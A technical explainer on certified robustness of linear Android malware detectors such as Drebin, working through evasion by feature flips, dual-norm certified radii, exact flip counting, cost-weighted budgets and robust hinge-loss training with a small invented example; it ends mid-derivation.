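# Certified robustness of linear malware classifiers under bounded feature changes

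## How a linear malware detector works and what an attacker can change

Malware is software built to harm the person who runs it, for instance by stealing data or sending text messages to premium-rate numbers. A malware detector classifies a program file as malicious or benign. Many detectors do this with a rule that a learning algorithm finds from labeled examples of both classes. Malware authors respond by altering their files until the rule gives the wrong answer. Researchers who study certified robustness try to prove, for a given file, that no alteration within a stated limit can succeed. Such proofs are simplest for linear classifiers, which add up fixed weights for the features they find in a file. Android malware has become the usual test case.

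### Reading a program without running it

Antivirus products long relied on signatures, patterns that analysts extract from known malware. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, point out that extracting signatures is tedious and that attackers can evade them by repacking or encrypting a file. The volume of malware is also a problem, and they cite the security company Kaspersky's counts of 21.6 million unique malicious files in 2018 and 33.4 million in 2020.

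Automated systems can examine a program through dynamic analysis, which runs it in a sealed environment and observes what it does, or static analysis, which reads the file without running it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that dynamic analysis takes more time and equipment than static analysis, and that malware can check for a virtual machine and hold back its payload. Static analysis can miss part of a file's content if it is obfuscated.

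*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) described a static detector for Android light enough to run on the phone, where it took ten seconds per app on average. Drebin reads the manifest, a file in which every Android app declares its components and the access it needs, and the dex code, which is the compiled program. It collects eight groups of text strings from them.

| Read from | Feature group | What the strings record |
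|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | Requests for the camera, GPS and so on |
| Manifest | Requested permissions | Access the user must grant, such as SEND_SMS |
| Manifest | App components | Names of screens, background services and other parts |
| Manifest | Filtered intents | System or app messages the app listens for, such as "the phone has restarted" |
| Code | Restricted API calls | Calls to system functions that Android guards with a permission |
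| Code | Used permissions | Permissions that the app both requests and uses |
| Code | Suspicious API calls | Calls common in malware, such as reading the device's ID |
| Code | Network addresses | IP addresses, hostnames and URLs |

Each distinct string then becomes one position in a long vector, holding 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. This conversion from file to vector is called feature extraction. Arp and colleagues' vectors had about 545,000 positions, nearly all of them 0 for any one app. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) counted a median of 199 strings per app across 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. The vector does not record the strings' order or how they are connected. It can show that an app reads the device's ID and contains a certain URL, but not whether it sends the ID to that URL.

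Researchers still use this design. *DeepTrust* (2025) uses Drebin features from ELSA-RAMD, a current robustness benchmark, where the vector has grown to 1,461,078 positions. Implementations vary. The extractor that Herzog and colleagues use has nine feature groups, and many researchers keep only the 10,000 most informative features.

### The weighted sum

The other half of the detector is the classifier, which sees only the vector. A linear classifier stores one number, a weight, for each feature and computes a score:

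f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the feature vector, w the list of weights, d the number of features and b a constant, the bias. Since every x is 0 or 1, w·x is the total weight of the features the app has. The verdict is malicious when f(x) is at least 0, so positive weights push towards a malicious verdict and negative weights towards a benign one. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write Drebin's rule in this form. Arp and colleagues used no bias term and compared w·x with a threshold t, which is equivalent to setting b = −t except when w·x equals t exactly.

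The following invented detector has six features, few enough to check by hand. Sample A is a malicious app with the first four.

| Feature | Weight | Sample A |
|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS permission | +1.2 | 1 |
| READ_CONTACTS permission | +0.6 | 1 |
| Device-ID call | +0.9 | 1 |
| Suspicious URL | +0.7 | 1 |
| Common interface-library call | −0.8 | 0 |
| Sharing intent filter | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bias | −1.2 | |

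Sample A scores 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.7 − 1.2 = 2.2, so the verdict is malicious.

Weights of this size are realistic. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that hides in copies of popular apps and sends expensive text messages, Arp and colleagues report an average contribution of 0.84 from the SEND_SMS permission and 1.12 from a feature for sending messages. Because the score is a sum, Drebin can list each feature's contribution to explain its verdict to the phone's owner. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the same contributions.

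The example also shows how a linear detector can make mistakes without an attacker. A harmless messaging app that has the SEND_SMS and READ_CONTACTS permissions and no other features from the table scores 0.6, so the detector flags it. If the app also contained the common interface-library call, it would score −0.2 and pass. Arp and colleagues found this pattern in Drebin's actual false alarms. Most of the wrongly flagged apps used text messaging and sensitive data but showed little benign behaviour. Drebin also missed apps from Gappusin, a malware family that mainly downloads other malicious apps, because they had too few suspicious features of their own to reach the threshold.

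### Where the weights come from

Drebin learns its weights with a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Write yᵢ = +1 if training app i is malware and yᵢ = −1 if it is benign. Training then chooses w and b to make this quantity as small as possible:

½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. If sample A were in the training set, it would add nothing to the sum, because 1 − 2.2 is below zero. A malicious app scoring 0.3 is on the correct side of the boundary but still has a loss of 0.7, and one scoring −0.5 has a loss of 1.5. Training therefore pushes each app's score towards being on the correct side and at least 1 away from the boundary.

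The term ½ w·w penalises large weights. The distance from the boundary, where f(x) = 0, to the points where f(x) = 1 is 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of the weight vector, so smaller weights mean a wider gap. The constant C sets how much training errors count relative to that width. Demontis and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on C until it became large enough to cause overfitting. The objective uses the training apps as collected and does not explicitly model how someone might change an app afterwards.

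### Detection rate and false positives

The detection rate is the share of malware that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign apps that it flags. Lowering the bias can reduce false positives, but it can also reduce the detection rate. In the example, if the bias is lowered from −1.2 to −2.0, the detector no longer flags the messaging app, which now scores −0.2, and still catches sample A at 1.4. But it misses a malicious app with only the SEND_SMS permission and the suspicious URL, whose score drops from 0.7 to −0.1.

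Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate, commonly at 1%, and report the detection rate at that level. At 1%, Drebin caught 94% of malware. Arp and colleagues trained it on a random two thirds of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of ten such runs. They cite a figure of 41 installed apps per American smartphone in 2012, so a 1% rate would mean about two false alarms for every five phones. They considered this acceptable, but the commercial scanners they compared had false positive rates between 0% and 0.3%.

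A random split also mixes old and new apps in both halves, which makes the test easier than real use. Herzog and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, adding 400 newly labelled apps every month. Its F1 score was 30.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, so the score isn't directly comparable with the 94%, but it is poor. This matters for guarantees because proving that a malicious verdict is stable is of little use for malware the detector never flags.

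### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious file so that it still works but the detector classifies it as benign. The attacker does not change the detector. Certificates against evasion do not cover poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the detector's training data.

Herzog and colleagues trace the basic trick to Lowd and Meek, who showed more than twenty years ago, before Android, that spammers could get past word-based filters by adding "good words" typical of legitimate email. The trick works against a weighted sum because benign evidence cancels malicious evidence wherever it comes from. For example, adding the interface-library call to sample A lowers its score from 2.2 to 1.4 without changing the malicious part of the app.

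Adding features is generally easier than removing them. Demontis and colleagues explain that adding a permission to the manifest leaves the app's existing functions intact, while deleting one the malware depends on breaks it. Attackers can hide some code features, at the risk of crashing the app or introducing new suspicious features. In the tests by Demontis and colleagues, the simulated attacker could add any feature but remove only those found in the code.

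They then measured how fast detection falls when the attacker knows the weights and changes the most influential features first. At 1% false positives, Drebin's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes. Sec-SVM, a version they trained with a limit on each weight, fell that far only after fifteen. The difference is due to the size of the largest weights. In the worst case, a single change could lower Drebin's score by about 2.5 on average, which is more than sample A's whole score, compared with 0.5 for Sec-SVM.

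Few real attackers know the exact weights, as Demontis and colleagues concede. They use an attacker who does as an upper bound on the damage. A proof should also assume the attacker knows the weights, because a guarantee that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails as soon as the weights leak.

### Feature space and problem space

Those experiments altered vectors, but a real attacker has to alter files. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalized this distinction in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space is the set of actual objects, here app files, and the feature space is the set of vectors the classifier works on. Feature extraction, written φ, maps a file z to its vector x = φ(z). In general φ has no inverse, because two different apps can share one vector and some vectors belong to no working app.

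An attacker who knows which feature vector would evade the detector must still find a working program that produces it. This problem hardly arises with images, because a set of pixel values is already a picture. Inserting one system call into a program may require further code to supply its inputs, and that code can switch on features the attacker didn't want. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features.

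These difficulties have not protected Drebin in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues worked with about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and automatically produced modified malware that evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM, usually within minutes per app. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports working modified apps that evaded the two classifiers every time. On average, this took 1.0 changed features for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, as few as an attack on the vectors alone required. The strongest attack by Herzog and colleagues also evaded both classifiers every time, though they calculated this result from the recorded feature effects of benign code fragments and did not rebuild each app.

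Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to limit the size of the change at all. In image recognition, the change is limited because the altered picture must still look right to a person. Gimenez and colleagues argue that this reason does not apply to malware. The victim never looks at the file's contents, so a large change matters little to the attacker as long as the program runs. Demontis and colleagues defend a limit because many changes risk breaking the program or leaving visible traces. The *DroidBreaker* figures suggest that bounded guarantees are of some use, because the attacks that succeed against Drebin are small. But they do not show that an attacker who needed thirty changes would be unable to make them, so a bound on the number of changes is best read as a claim about the attacker's effort.

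### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

A developer can test robustness by running known attacks and counting how many succeed. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, call the result an empirical robustness claim. The measured robustness depends on the attacks the developer ran, so a better attack can lower it. A single successful attack does not refute the claim, because a reported robustness of 90%, for example, already allows for some successful attacks.

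Averages of this kind can miss weak spots, as their own experiment with an image classifier illustrates. They mislabeled 1% of the training images, chosen because they were likely to lie near the decision boundary, and then checked whether small perturbations could restore the original label. This worked for 91.1% of the images whose wrong label the model had learned. A standard attack with the same size limit succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images. Because they planted the weak spots, the experiment doesn't measure how common such spots are in deployed models, let alone in malware detectors.

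A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the verdict on a given input. For a malicious verdict on a vector x, with S the set of vectors that the permitted changes can produce, it establishes that

f(x′) ≥ 0 for every x′ in S.

A claim that a classifier is robust over a set S is false if S contains even one counterexample. Often S contains everything up to a certain distance from x, and the largest distance for which the proof holds is the certified radius. For malware, only changes from a malicious verdict to a benign one matter, since no attacker wants the reverse. Gimenez and colleagues define robustness for files in this one direction: if permitted edits turn program P into P′, then a malicious verdict on P must imply a malicious verdict on P′. One of their detectors is proven to meet this definition for a stated set of edits. Another, ERDALT, learns from examples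 what attackers can do, and they describe it as only empirically robust.

Sample A shows the difference in miniature. Suppose the attacker may add features but not remove any. Only two of the six are missing, so S has four members:

- sample A unchanged, with a score of 2.2
- sample A with the interface-library call, 1.4
- sample A with the sharing intent filter, 1.7
- sample A with both, 0.9

All four are classified as malicious, which is a complete certificate. Testing only the interface-library call would have shown only that A withstands that one addition. Nobody can list every combination of hundreds of thousands of features, but a short formula gives the worst-case linear score without listing the combinations.

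The certificate depends entirely on S. If the attacker can also remove features, dropping the SEND_SMS permission and the device-ID call while adding the interface-library call brings the score to −0.7, and the proof for additions does not cover this change. Whether the malware would still work without that permission depends on the program and cannot be determined from the weights. The proof also applies only to vectors, so it covers an edited file if and only if feature extraction turns that file into one of the four vectors on the list.

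## Calculating the exact guarantee for a linear score

Sample A lacked only two features, so four sums were enough to check every vector an attacker could produce by adding features. A real app lacks hundreds of thousands of features, which makes too many combinations to check one by one. With a linear score, the defender can still find the worst case exactly, because changing one feature moves the score by the same amount whatever values the other features have.

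### The certified radius

Let δ be the attacker's change to the vector x, so that the altered vector is x + δ. Its score is

f(x + δ) = w·(x + δ) + b = f(x) + w·δ

The attacker changes the score only through the last term, w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. To prove that the verdict holds, the defender needs a limit on how negative this term can become for a change of a given size. This limit depends on the norm, or measure of size, that the defender uses.

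| Norm | Size of the change δ | Matching measure of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | Largest absolute weight |
| ℓ2 | Ordinary length | Ordinary length |
| ℓ∞ | Largest absolute change to any one feature | Sum of the absolute weights |

The right-hand column gives the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖*. By Hölder's inequality, the absolute value of w·δ is at most ‖w‖* times the size of δ. For ℓ1, this holds because each product wᵢδᵢ is at most the largest absolute weight times the absolute change in feature i, and adding up these limits gives the largest absolute weight times the total absolute change. The same argument works for ℓ∞ with w and δ exchanged, and for ℓ2 the result is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

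A change of size ε therefore lowers the score by at most ε‖w‖*. The verdict stays malicious as long as f(x) − ε‖w‖* is at least 0, and the largest ε that satisfies this condition is the certified radius:

r(x) = f(x) / ‖w‖*

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) show in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that the radius in the ℓ2 case is the straight-line distance from x to the decision boundary. They count a score of exactly 0 as a changed verdict, but here 0 still means malicious, so the certificate includes changes whose size equals the radius.

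Dividing by the dual norm also makes classifiers comparable. If a developer doubles every weight and the bias, all scores double but no verdict changes. The radius stays the same too, because the dual norm doubles along with the score.

### Why the formula is exact for freely varying features

If features can take any value, an attacker can always lower the score by exactly ε‖w‖*, so no larger radius would be correct. Under ℓ1, the attacker does this by putting the entire change on the feature with the largest absolute weight. Under ℓ∞, the attacker moves every feature by ε, down if its weight is positive and up if it is negative. Under ℓ2, the best change is proportional to the weights, δ = −εw/‖w‖₂.

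Yes/no features can't vary freely. Flipping k of them gives a change of size k under ℓ1, √k under ℓ2 and 1 under ℓ∞. For sample A, with its score of 2.2, the three formulas give:

| Norm | Dual norm of the weights | Certified radius | Flips covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4.7 | 0.47 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 1.2 | 1.83 | 1 |

All three certificates are valid, but they cover feature vectors that no app can have. The worst ℓ1 change lowers the SEND_SMS feature from 1 to −0.83. The worst ℓ2 change leaves the SEND_SMS feature at 0.34 and the interface-library call feature at 0.44.

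Estimating the radius by trying random changes makes a classifier look much more robust than it is. Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten fours from fives. The smallest change that altered its verdict had an average length of 0.08, while random changes could reach an average length of 0.97 and still alter the verdict no more than 1% of the time. They prove that for linear classifiers the ratio between these lengths grows with the square root of the number of features. For Drebin's original vectors, which have 545,000 positions, their theorem gives a ratio above 200 at the same 1% tolerance. Their random changes are not yes/no flips, but random flips have a similar weakness because those that raise the score partly cancel those that lower it.

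### Counting flips

For yes/no features, the defender can calculate the worst case directly, without norms. Removing a feature the app has lowers the score by wᵢ, and adding one it lacks lowers the score by −wᵢ. The defender calculates this loss for each flip the attacker may make, drops the flips that would not lower the score, and sorts the rest by loss, largest first. The defender then subtracts the losses one by one until the score would fall below 0.

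| Flip to sample A | Loss | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.2 |
| Remove SEND_SMS permission | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Remove device-ID call | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Add common interface-library call | 0.8 | −0.7 |

The certificate covers any two flips but not three. It is valid because no two flips can lower the score by more than the sum of the two largest losses. It is also exact, because an attacker can evade the classifier by making the three flips in the table. The defender's calculation also finds the best attack, provided that the attacker can make each flip independently and that every flip counts equally toward the limit.

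The ℓ1 formula does not certify the second flip because it assumes that every flip lowers the score by the largest weight. Two flips at 1.2 each would lower sample A's score by 2.4, which is more than the score itself, but the two most damaging flips actually lower it by 2.1. Demontis and colleagues showed more generally that when an attacker changes K features, the average drop per feature is at most the mean of the K largest absolute weights, which is at most the largest one. The ℓ1 radius is therefore close to the exact count when the largest weights are nearly equal, and well below it when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

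The calculation adapts to an attacker who can only add features. For sample A, only two losses remain, 0.8 and 0.5, and the worst score is 0.9, the same as listing all four vectors gave. Sample B, however, has no certificate for even one addition. It is a malicious app with only the SEND_SMS permission and the suspicious URL, and adding the interface-library call lowers its score from 0.7 to −0.1.

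Sorting half a million numbers takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. The exact guarantee can be harder to calculate for other kinds of classifier. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that, for linear classifiers and decision trees, an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether k or fewer flips can change a verdict. For neural networks with hidden layers, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows.

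### When some flips cost more than others

Removing a feature is usually harder than adding one, so a defender may prefer to limit the attacker's total effort. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) analysed spammers who need a different amount of effort for each change and give up when the total exceeds what evasion is worth to them. Their naive Bayes spam filter adds up one number per feature, so the attacker faces the same kind of sum as with Drebin.

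Sorting no longer finds the best attack when costs are unequal. Suppose each addition to sample A costs 1, removing the SEND_SMS permission costs 3, any other removal costs 2, and the attacker has a budget of 5.

- An attacker who makes the most damaging flips first removes the permission and the device-ID call. This uses the whole budget and leaves a score of 0.1.
- An attacker who starts with the largest loss per unit of cost makes both additions and removes the device-ID call. The score is then exactly 0, which is still malicious, and the one remaining unit buys nothing.
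- An attacker who makes both additions and removes the permission also spends 5, and brings the score to −0.3.

A defender who relied on either sorting rule would issue a false certificate, because a certificate needs a limit that no combination of flips can exceed. An attacker who uses a good but imperfect search only misses some opportunities.

This is a form of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Dalvi and colleagues show that finding the evasion that takes the least effort is NP-hard, but in practice it is often manageable. They round the losses in score to whole steps, then work through the features one at a time to find the least effort needed to lose each possible amount. The running time grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of possible feature values. To get a proof from this method, a defender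 must round every loss up, since rounding down could hide a successful attack.

There is also a quick test that needs no search. The attacker can't lower the score by more than the budget times the largest loss per unit of cost. For sample A the largest ratio is 0.8, from the interface-library call, so the test certifies budgets up to 2.2/0.8 = 2.75, well below the cheapest evasion's cost of 5. A better limit comes from taking flips in order of loss per unit of cost, highest first, and counting a fraction of the last one if the budget doesn't cover it. Real flips can't be fractional, so allowing fractions can only overstate the attacker's power. This limit certifies budgets up to 4, and no method could do better, since all the costs in the example are whole numbers and the cheapest evasion costs 5.

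### When one flip requires another

Features in a real program depend on each other. Suppose every working app that contains the common interface-library call must also contain the device-ID call. An attacker who added the first call to sample B would also have to add the second, which would raise the score from 0.7 to 0.8. Adding the sharing intent filter instead would lower the score only to 0.2. No possible addition would then change sample B's classification, but the simple calculation treats flips as independent and so cannot certify the sample against even one.

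The simple calculation is conservative because it covers every vector that an attacker can produce within the limit, along with others that the attacker can't. If the score stays at or above 0 for all of them, it does so for the ones the attacker can produce. However, the defender sometimes fails to certify an app even though the attacker can't push its score below 0 within the limit.

Using the dependencies exactly can take a lot of computation. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers a linear classifier together with a second linear rule that determines which vectors are allowed. Finding how many flips are needed to change the verdict is easy for the classifier alone but NP-hard once the second rule applies. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a defender may still be able to handle particular simple dependencies quickly.

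Dependence causes a more serious problem when the defender counts edits to the file instead of flips in the vector. Drebin has one feature for a requested permission and another for a permission that the app both requests and uses. Deleting one line from the manifest can therefore flip two features, and a certificate for one flip does not cover that edit. To guarantee robustness to edits, the defender first has to know the largest number of flips one edit can cause.

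### Certified accuracy

The radius and the flip count describe one app, so to describe a classifier, researchers calculate them for every app in a test set. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) defines certified accuracy at radius r as the share of all malicious test samples that the classifier flags and that have a certificate for changes of size r. At r = 0, this is the ordinary detection rate.

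A test set of four malicious apps shows how the figure behaves. Samples C and D are new, and the classifier misses D.

| Sample | Features present | Score | Flips covered, all flips permitted | Flips covered, additions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SEND_SMS, READ_CONTACTS, device-ID call, URL | 2.2 | 2 | Any number |
| B | SEND_SMS, URL | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | SEND_SMS, device-ID call, URL, interface-library call | 0.8 | 0 | Any number |
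| D | Device-ID call | −0.3 | Missed | Missed |

The detection rate is 75%. If the attacker may flip any feature, certified accuracy falls to 25% at one flip, stays there at two and reaches 0% at three. If the attacker can only add features, certified accuracy is 50% for one or more additions. The classifier and the apps are the same in both cases, so a certified accuracy means little without the list of permitted changes.

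For most classifiers, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the detection rate under attack. For a linear classifier with independent flips the two are equal, because the best attack needs exactly the calculated number of flips to evade detection. The detection rates that Demontis and colleagues measured under attack, such as Drebin's 60% after two changes, can therefore serve as certified accuracies for the changes they allowed.

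Developers can raise certified accuracy by increasing the bias, even though this makes the classifier no better at separating malware from benign apps. A higher bias adds to every score, so every malicious verdict gains a larger radius, and a classifier that flags everything has an infinite one. Lowering the bias shrinks the radius. The lower bias of −2.0, which kept the harmless messaging app from being flagged, would cut sample A's guarantee from two flips to one. Certified accuracy is therefore informative only alongside the false positive rate. Pfrommer and colleagues compare classifiers at the threshold where accuracy is the same on both classes. For malware, comparing them at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 1%, would be more useful to a developer, since almost all the apps on a phone are benign.

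A certificate also applies to the original malicious app, before the attacker edits it. The defender can calculate one for malware already in a collection. But when an edited app scores below 0, the defender doesn't have the original and can't tell how many flips separate the two. Certified accuracy describes how well the classifier would still detect known malware if attackers modified that malware.

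The features limit how large the average radius of an accurate linear classifier can be. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, the average ℓ2 distance from a sample to the boundary is at most half the distance between the classes' mean vectors. With yes/no features, a mean vector lists how often each feature occurs in a class. Suppose that 100 features each differ in frequency by 30 percentage points between malware and benign apps, and that the rest don't differ at all. The mean vectors are then 3 apart, so the average ℓ2 radius is at most 1.5, enough to cover two flips. This bound doesn't limit the flip count itself, because exact counting can certify more flips than the ℓ2 radius does, as it did for sample A. But it shows that some of the fragility comes from the features and would remain with any training method.

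### Which measure suits malware

Much of the research on certified robustness uses the ℓ∞ norm, which suits small changes to every pixel of an image but not binary features. If the radius is below 1, no feature can flip, but at a radius of 1 any combination of features can, and few classifiers could give the same prediction for every combination.

*Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with BODMAS, a collection of malicious and benign programs, each described by 2,381 features. Some features are yes/no; others are counts, sizes or continuous quantities such as a file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look. The paper argues that a small ℓ∞ change to a yes/no feature has no meaning for the original file. Robinette and colleagues let every feature vary by a given percentage of its range, then repeated the test with only the discrete and continuous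 features varying. One of their models has no hidden layer, so it is a linear classifier, and it was 99% accurate on unaltered programs. The table shows the share of 100 test programs, both malicious and benign, for which they could prove that this model's verdict stays correct.

| Change allowed, as a share of each feature's range | All features vary | Only discrete and continuous features vary |
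|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 61% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 96% |

The difference arises because the dual norm of ℓ∞ makes the possible loss a sum over all the features that may vary, so leaving most of them out makes the sum much smaller. The classifier is no more robust in the right-hand column than in the left. The 96% shows that small shifts in the remaining features rarely matter, but it does not cover an attacker who changes a yes/no feature completely. Linear models are also much simpler to verify. In this experiment, two verifiers gave identical results for the linear model but certified different numbers of programs for networks with hidden layers.

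For a detector like Drebin, the number of flips is the most natural measure. It corresponds to ℓ1 for yes/no features, and the defender can calculate it exactly. It still treats every flip as equally easy. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, propose bounds that differ between features. They replace the usual limit on the size of δ with

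‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the change before one measures it. In the simplest version Ω holds one number per feature, and a larger number makes that feature more expensive to change. For a linear classifier, the defender then divides each weight by its feature's number before taking the dual norm. If those numbers are the costs from the budget example and the norm is ℓ1, sample A's radius is 2.75, the same as in the quick test by Dalvi and colleagues.

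The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of Ω, and Erdemir and colleagues try several. One blocks changes to features that known attacks don't alter. Others allow larger changes to features that have more influence on the verdict, or treat a change as small if it follows correlations in the training data.

Their malware experiments concern adversarial training, in which a developer trains a neural network on examples altered to fool it. For PDF malware, they tested the networks against EvadeML, an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects in the actual files.

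| Training of the PDF malware network | Accuracy on unaltered files | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.52% | 11.1% |
| Adversarial, same bound for all features | 97.64% | 87.4% |
| Adversarial, bounds based on correlations among benign files | 97.83% | 92.9% |

Non-uniform bounds also gave better results than uniform ones against attacks on Windows programs. This is good evidence that non-uniform bounds resemble real attacks more closely, but none of these malware figures is a certificate. Erdemir and colleagues report certificates only for a Twitter spam detector. With the same network, they certified 34.7% of spammers under the uniform bound and 80.2% under a correlation-based one. Those percentages refer to different sets of changes, so the increase does not mean that the network resists more attacks.

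Bounds learned from data have a further weakness, because an attacker does not have to respect the correlations in a training set, and a change that looks unusual may be easy to make. A bound based on how much effort edits take or what they can achieve is harder to establish, but it gives the certificate a clearer meaning.

### A similar formula for some neural networks

The dual-norm formula also works, in a weaker form, for classifiers whose score is a convex function of the features. A convex function curves upwards, so it never falls below any of its tangents. If g is such a score and ∇g(x) is its slope at x, then for every change δ

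g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

The right-hand side is a linear score with ∇g(x) in place of the weights. If it stays above 0, so does the true score. Pfrommer and colleagues use this to certify what they call feature-convex networks. These first apply a simple fixed map, written here as ψ, and then a neural network g with restrictions on its weights that make it convex. Their certified radius is

r(x) = g(ψ(x)) / (L · ‖∇g(ψ(x))‖*)

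where L is the most that ψ can magnify the size of a change. If g is linear and ψ leaves its input as it is, L is 1, the slope is w everywhere, and the formula is the one for linear classifiers.

A tangent limits how far the score can fall but not how far it can rise. The guarantee can therefore protect only malicious verdicts, which are the ones that matter for malware.

Unlike the linear formula, this one can understate the true radius. Consider a score that is the larger of two linear scores, which makes it convex. Suppose that for some app the first score is 2.2 with a largest weight of 1.2, and the second is 2.0 with a largest weight of 0.5. The tangent equals the first score, so the formula gives an ℓ1 radius of 2.2/1.2 ≈ 1.83. But the attacker has to bring both scores below 0, and bringing the second below 0 takes an ℓ1 change of more than 2.0/0.5 = 4.

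Convexity also restricts what a network can learn. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) reports that a version without the initial map reached only 73.4% accuracy even on its own training photographs of cats and dogs. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex network exists that classifies all of those images correctly, so the shortfall comes from the training, not the design.

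Pfrommer and colleagues ran their malware experiment on Malimg, a collection that represents each malicious file as a picture with one pixel per byte. The ℓ1 radii were about a hundred times larger than those from randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many randomly altered copies of an input. Calculating a radius took 0.003 seconds per file, compared with nearly two minutes for smoothing. They suggest that ℓ1 works so well with large inputs because the dual norm is the largest slope for any one pixel, and a classifier that uses many pixels tends to depend less on each.

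Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 radius of r means that an attacker could change any r bytes to any values without altering the verdict. Pfrommer and colleagues call this guarantee mainly illustrative. Reordering unrelated instructions leaves a program's behaviour unchanged but can alter enough bytes to exceed the radius. The task was also narrower than malware detection, since Malimg contains only malware and the network had to distinguish one family, Allaple.A, from the others.

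## Training a linear classifier to have a larger guarantee

A malicious app's certified radius is its score divided by the dual norm of the weights, so to enlarge the radius, training must raise the scores of malicious apps relative to that norm. Standard support vector machine training does this only indirectly. It uses the apps as collected, and it penalises the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is the dual norm for ℓ2 changes, whereas an attacker evading a Drebin-style detector flips whole features.

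### The worst-case hinge loss

The most direct remedy is to train against the attacker's best change. The ordinary hinge loss of an app with label y is max(0, 1 − y f(x)). Suppose the attacker may make any change δ of size up to ε. The loss grows as y f(x) falls, so the worst change is the one that lowers y f(x) the most, and for a linear score that drop is exactly ε‖w‖*. The largest loss the attacker can cause is therefore

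max(0, 1 − y f(x) + ε‖w‖*)

Sample A scores 2.2, and under ℓ1 the dual norm is its detector's largest weight, 1.2.

| Size of the ℓ1 change, ε | Worst-case score | Worst-case hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

For a malicious app, this loss is above 1 exactly when the formula gives no certificate for ε. The total loss over the malicious training apps is therefore an upper bound on the number of those apps without a certificate, and reducing the total loss in training lowers that bound.

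Setting ε = 2 also changes which weights give a low loss. Adding 0.1 to the SEND_SMS weight raises sample A's score by 0.1 but increases the attacker's largest possible drop by 0.2, so the loss goes up. If each of sample A's four features instead had a weight of 0.85, their total, and so the score, would stay the same, but the loss at ε = 2 would fall from 1.2 to 0.5. However, the score of sample B, which has only the SEND_SMS permission and the suspicious URL, would drop from 0.7 to 0.5.

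The formula is as conservative here as it was for certificates. The lowest score sample A can actually reach after two flips is 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.9 instead of 1.2. A developer could train on this exact loss, since it is still a convex function of the weights and bias, but would have to find the most damaging flips for every app at each training step. The exact loss can also account for attackers' goals and abilities. Nobody edits a benign app to get it flagged, so benign apps can keep the ordinary hinge loss. If attackers can only add features, sample A's lowest score is 0.9 and its loss is 0.1.

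*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this problem, which is to choose the classifier that minimises the average loss after the worst permitted change to each app. For most neural networks, developers can't calculate the worst change exactly, so they run an attack and train on whatever it finds. The result then depends on the attack. In *REPLICANT*, a detector trained against an older attack was over five times more vulnerable to the paper's new attack than a detector trained against the new one. With a linear score, the developer calculates the worst change exactly, so a cleverer attack within the same limit can't do better. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the limit. The hardened detectors in *REPLICANT* became less robust as attackers gained edits that the defender had not trained on.

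### What ordinary regularization protects against

The penalty on large weights in standard training is a form of regularization, which usually serves to stop a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it also solves a worst-case problem, though a milder one. In their version the attacker has one budget c for the whole training set and can divide it among the apps in any way. Training against this attacker is equivalent to minimising

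c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

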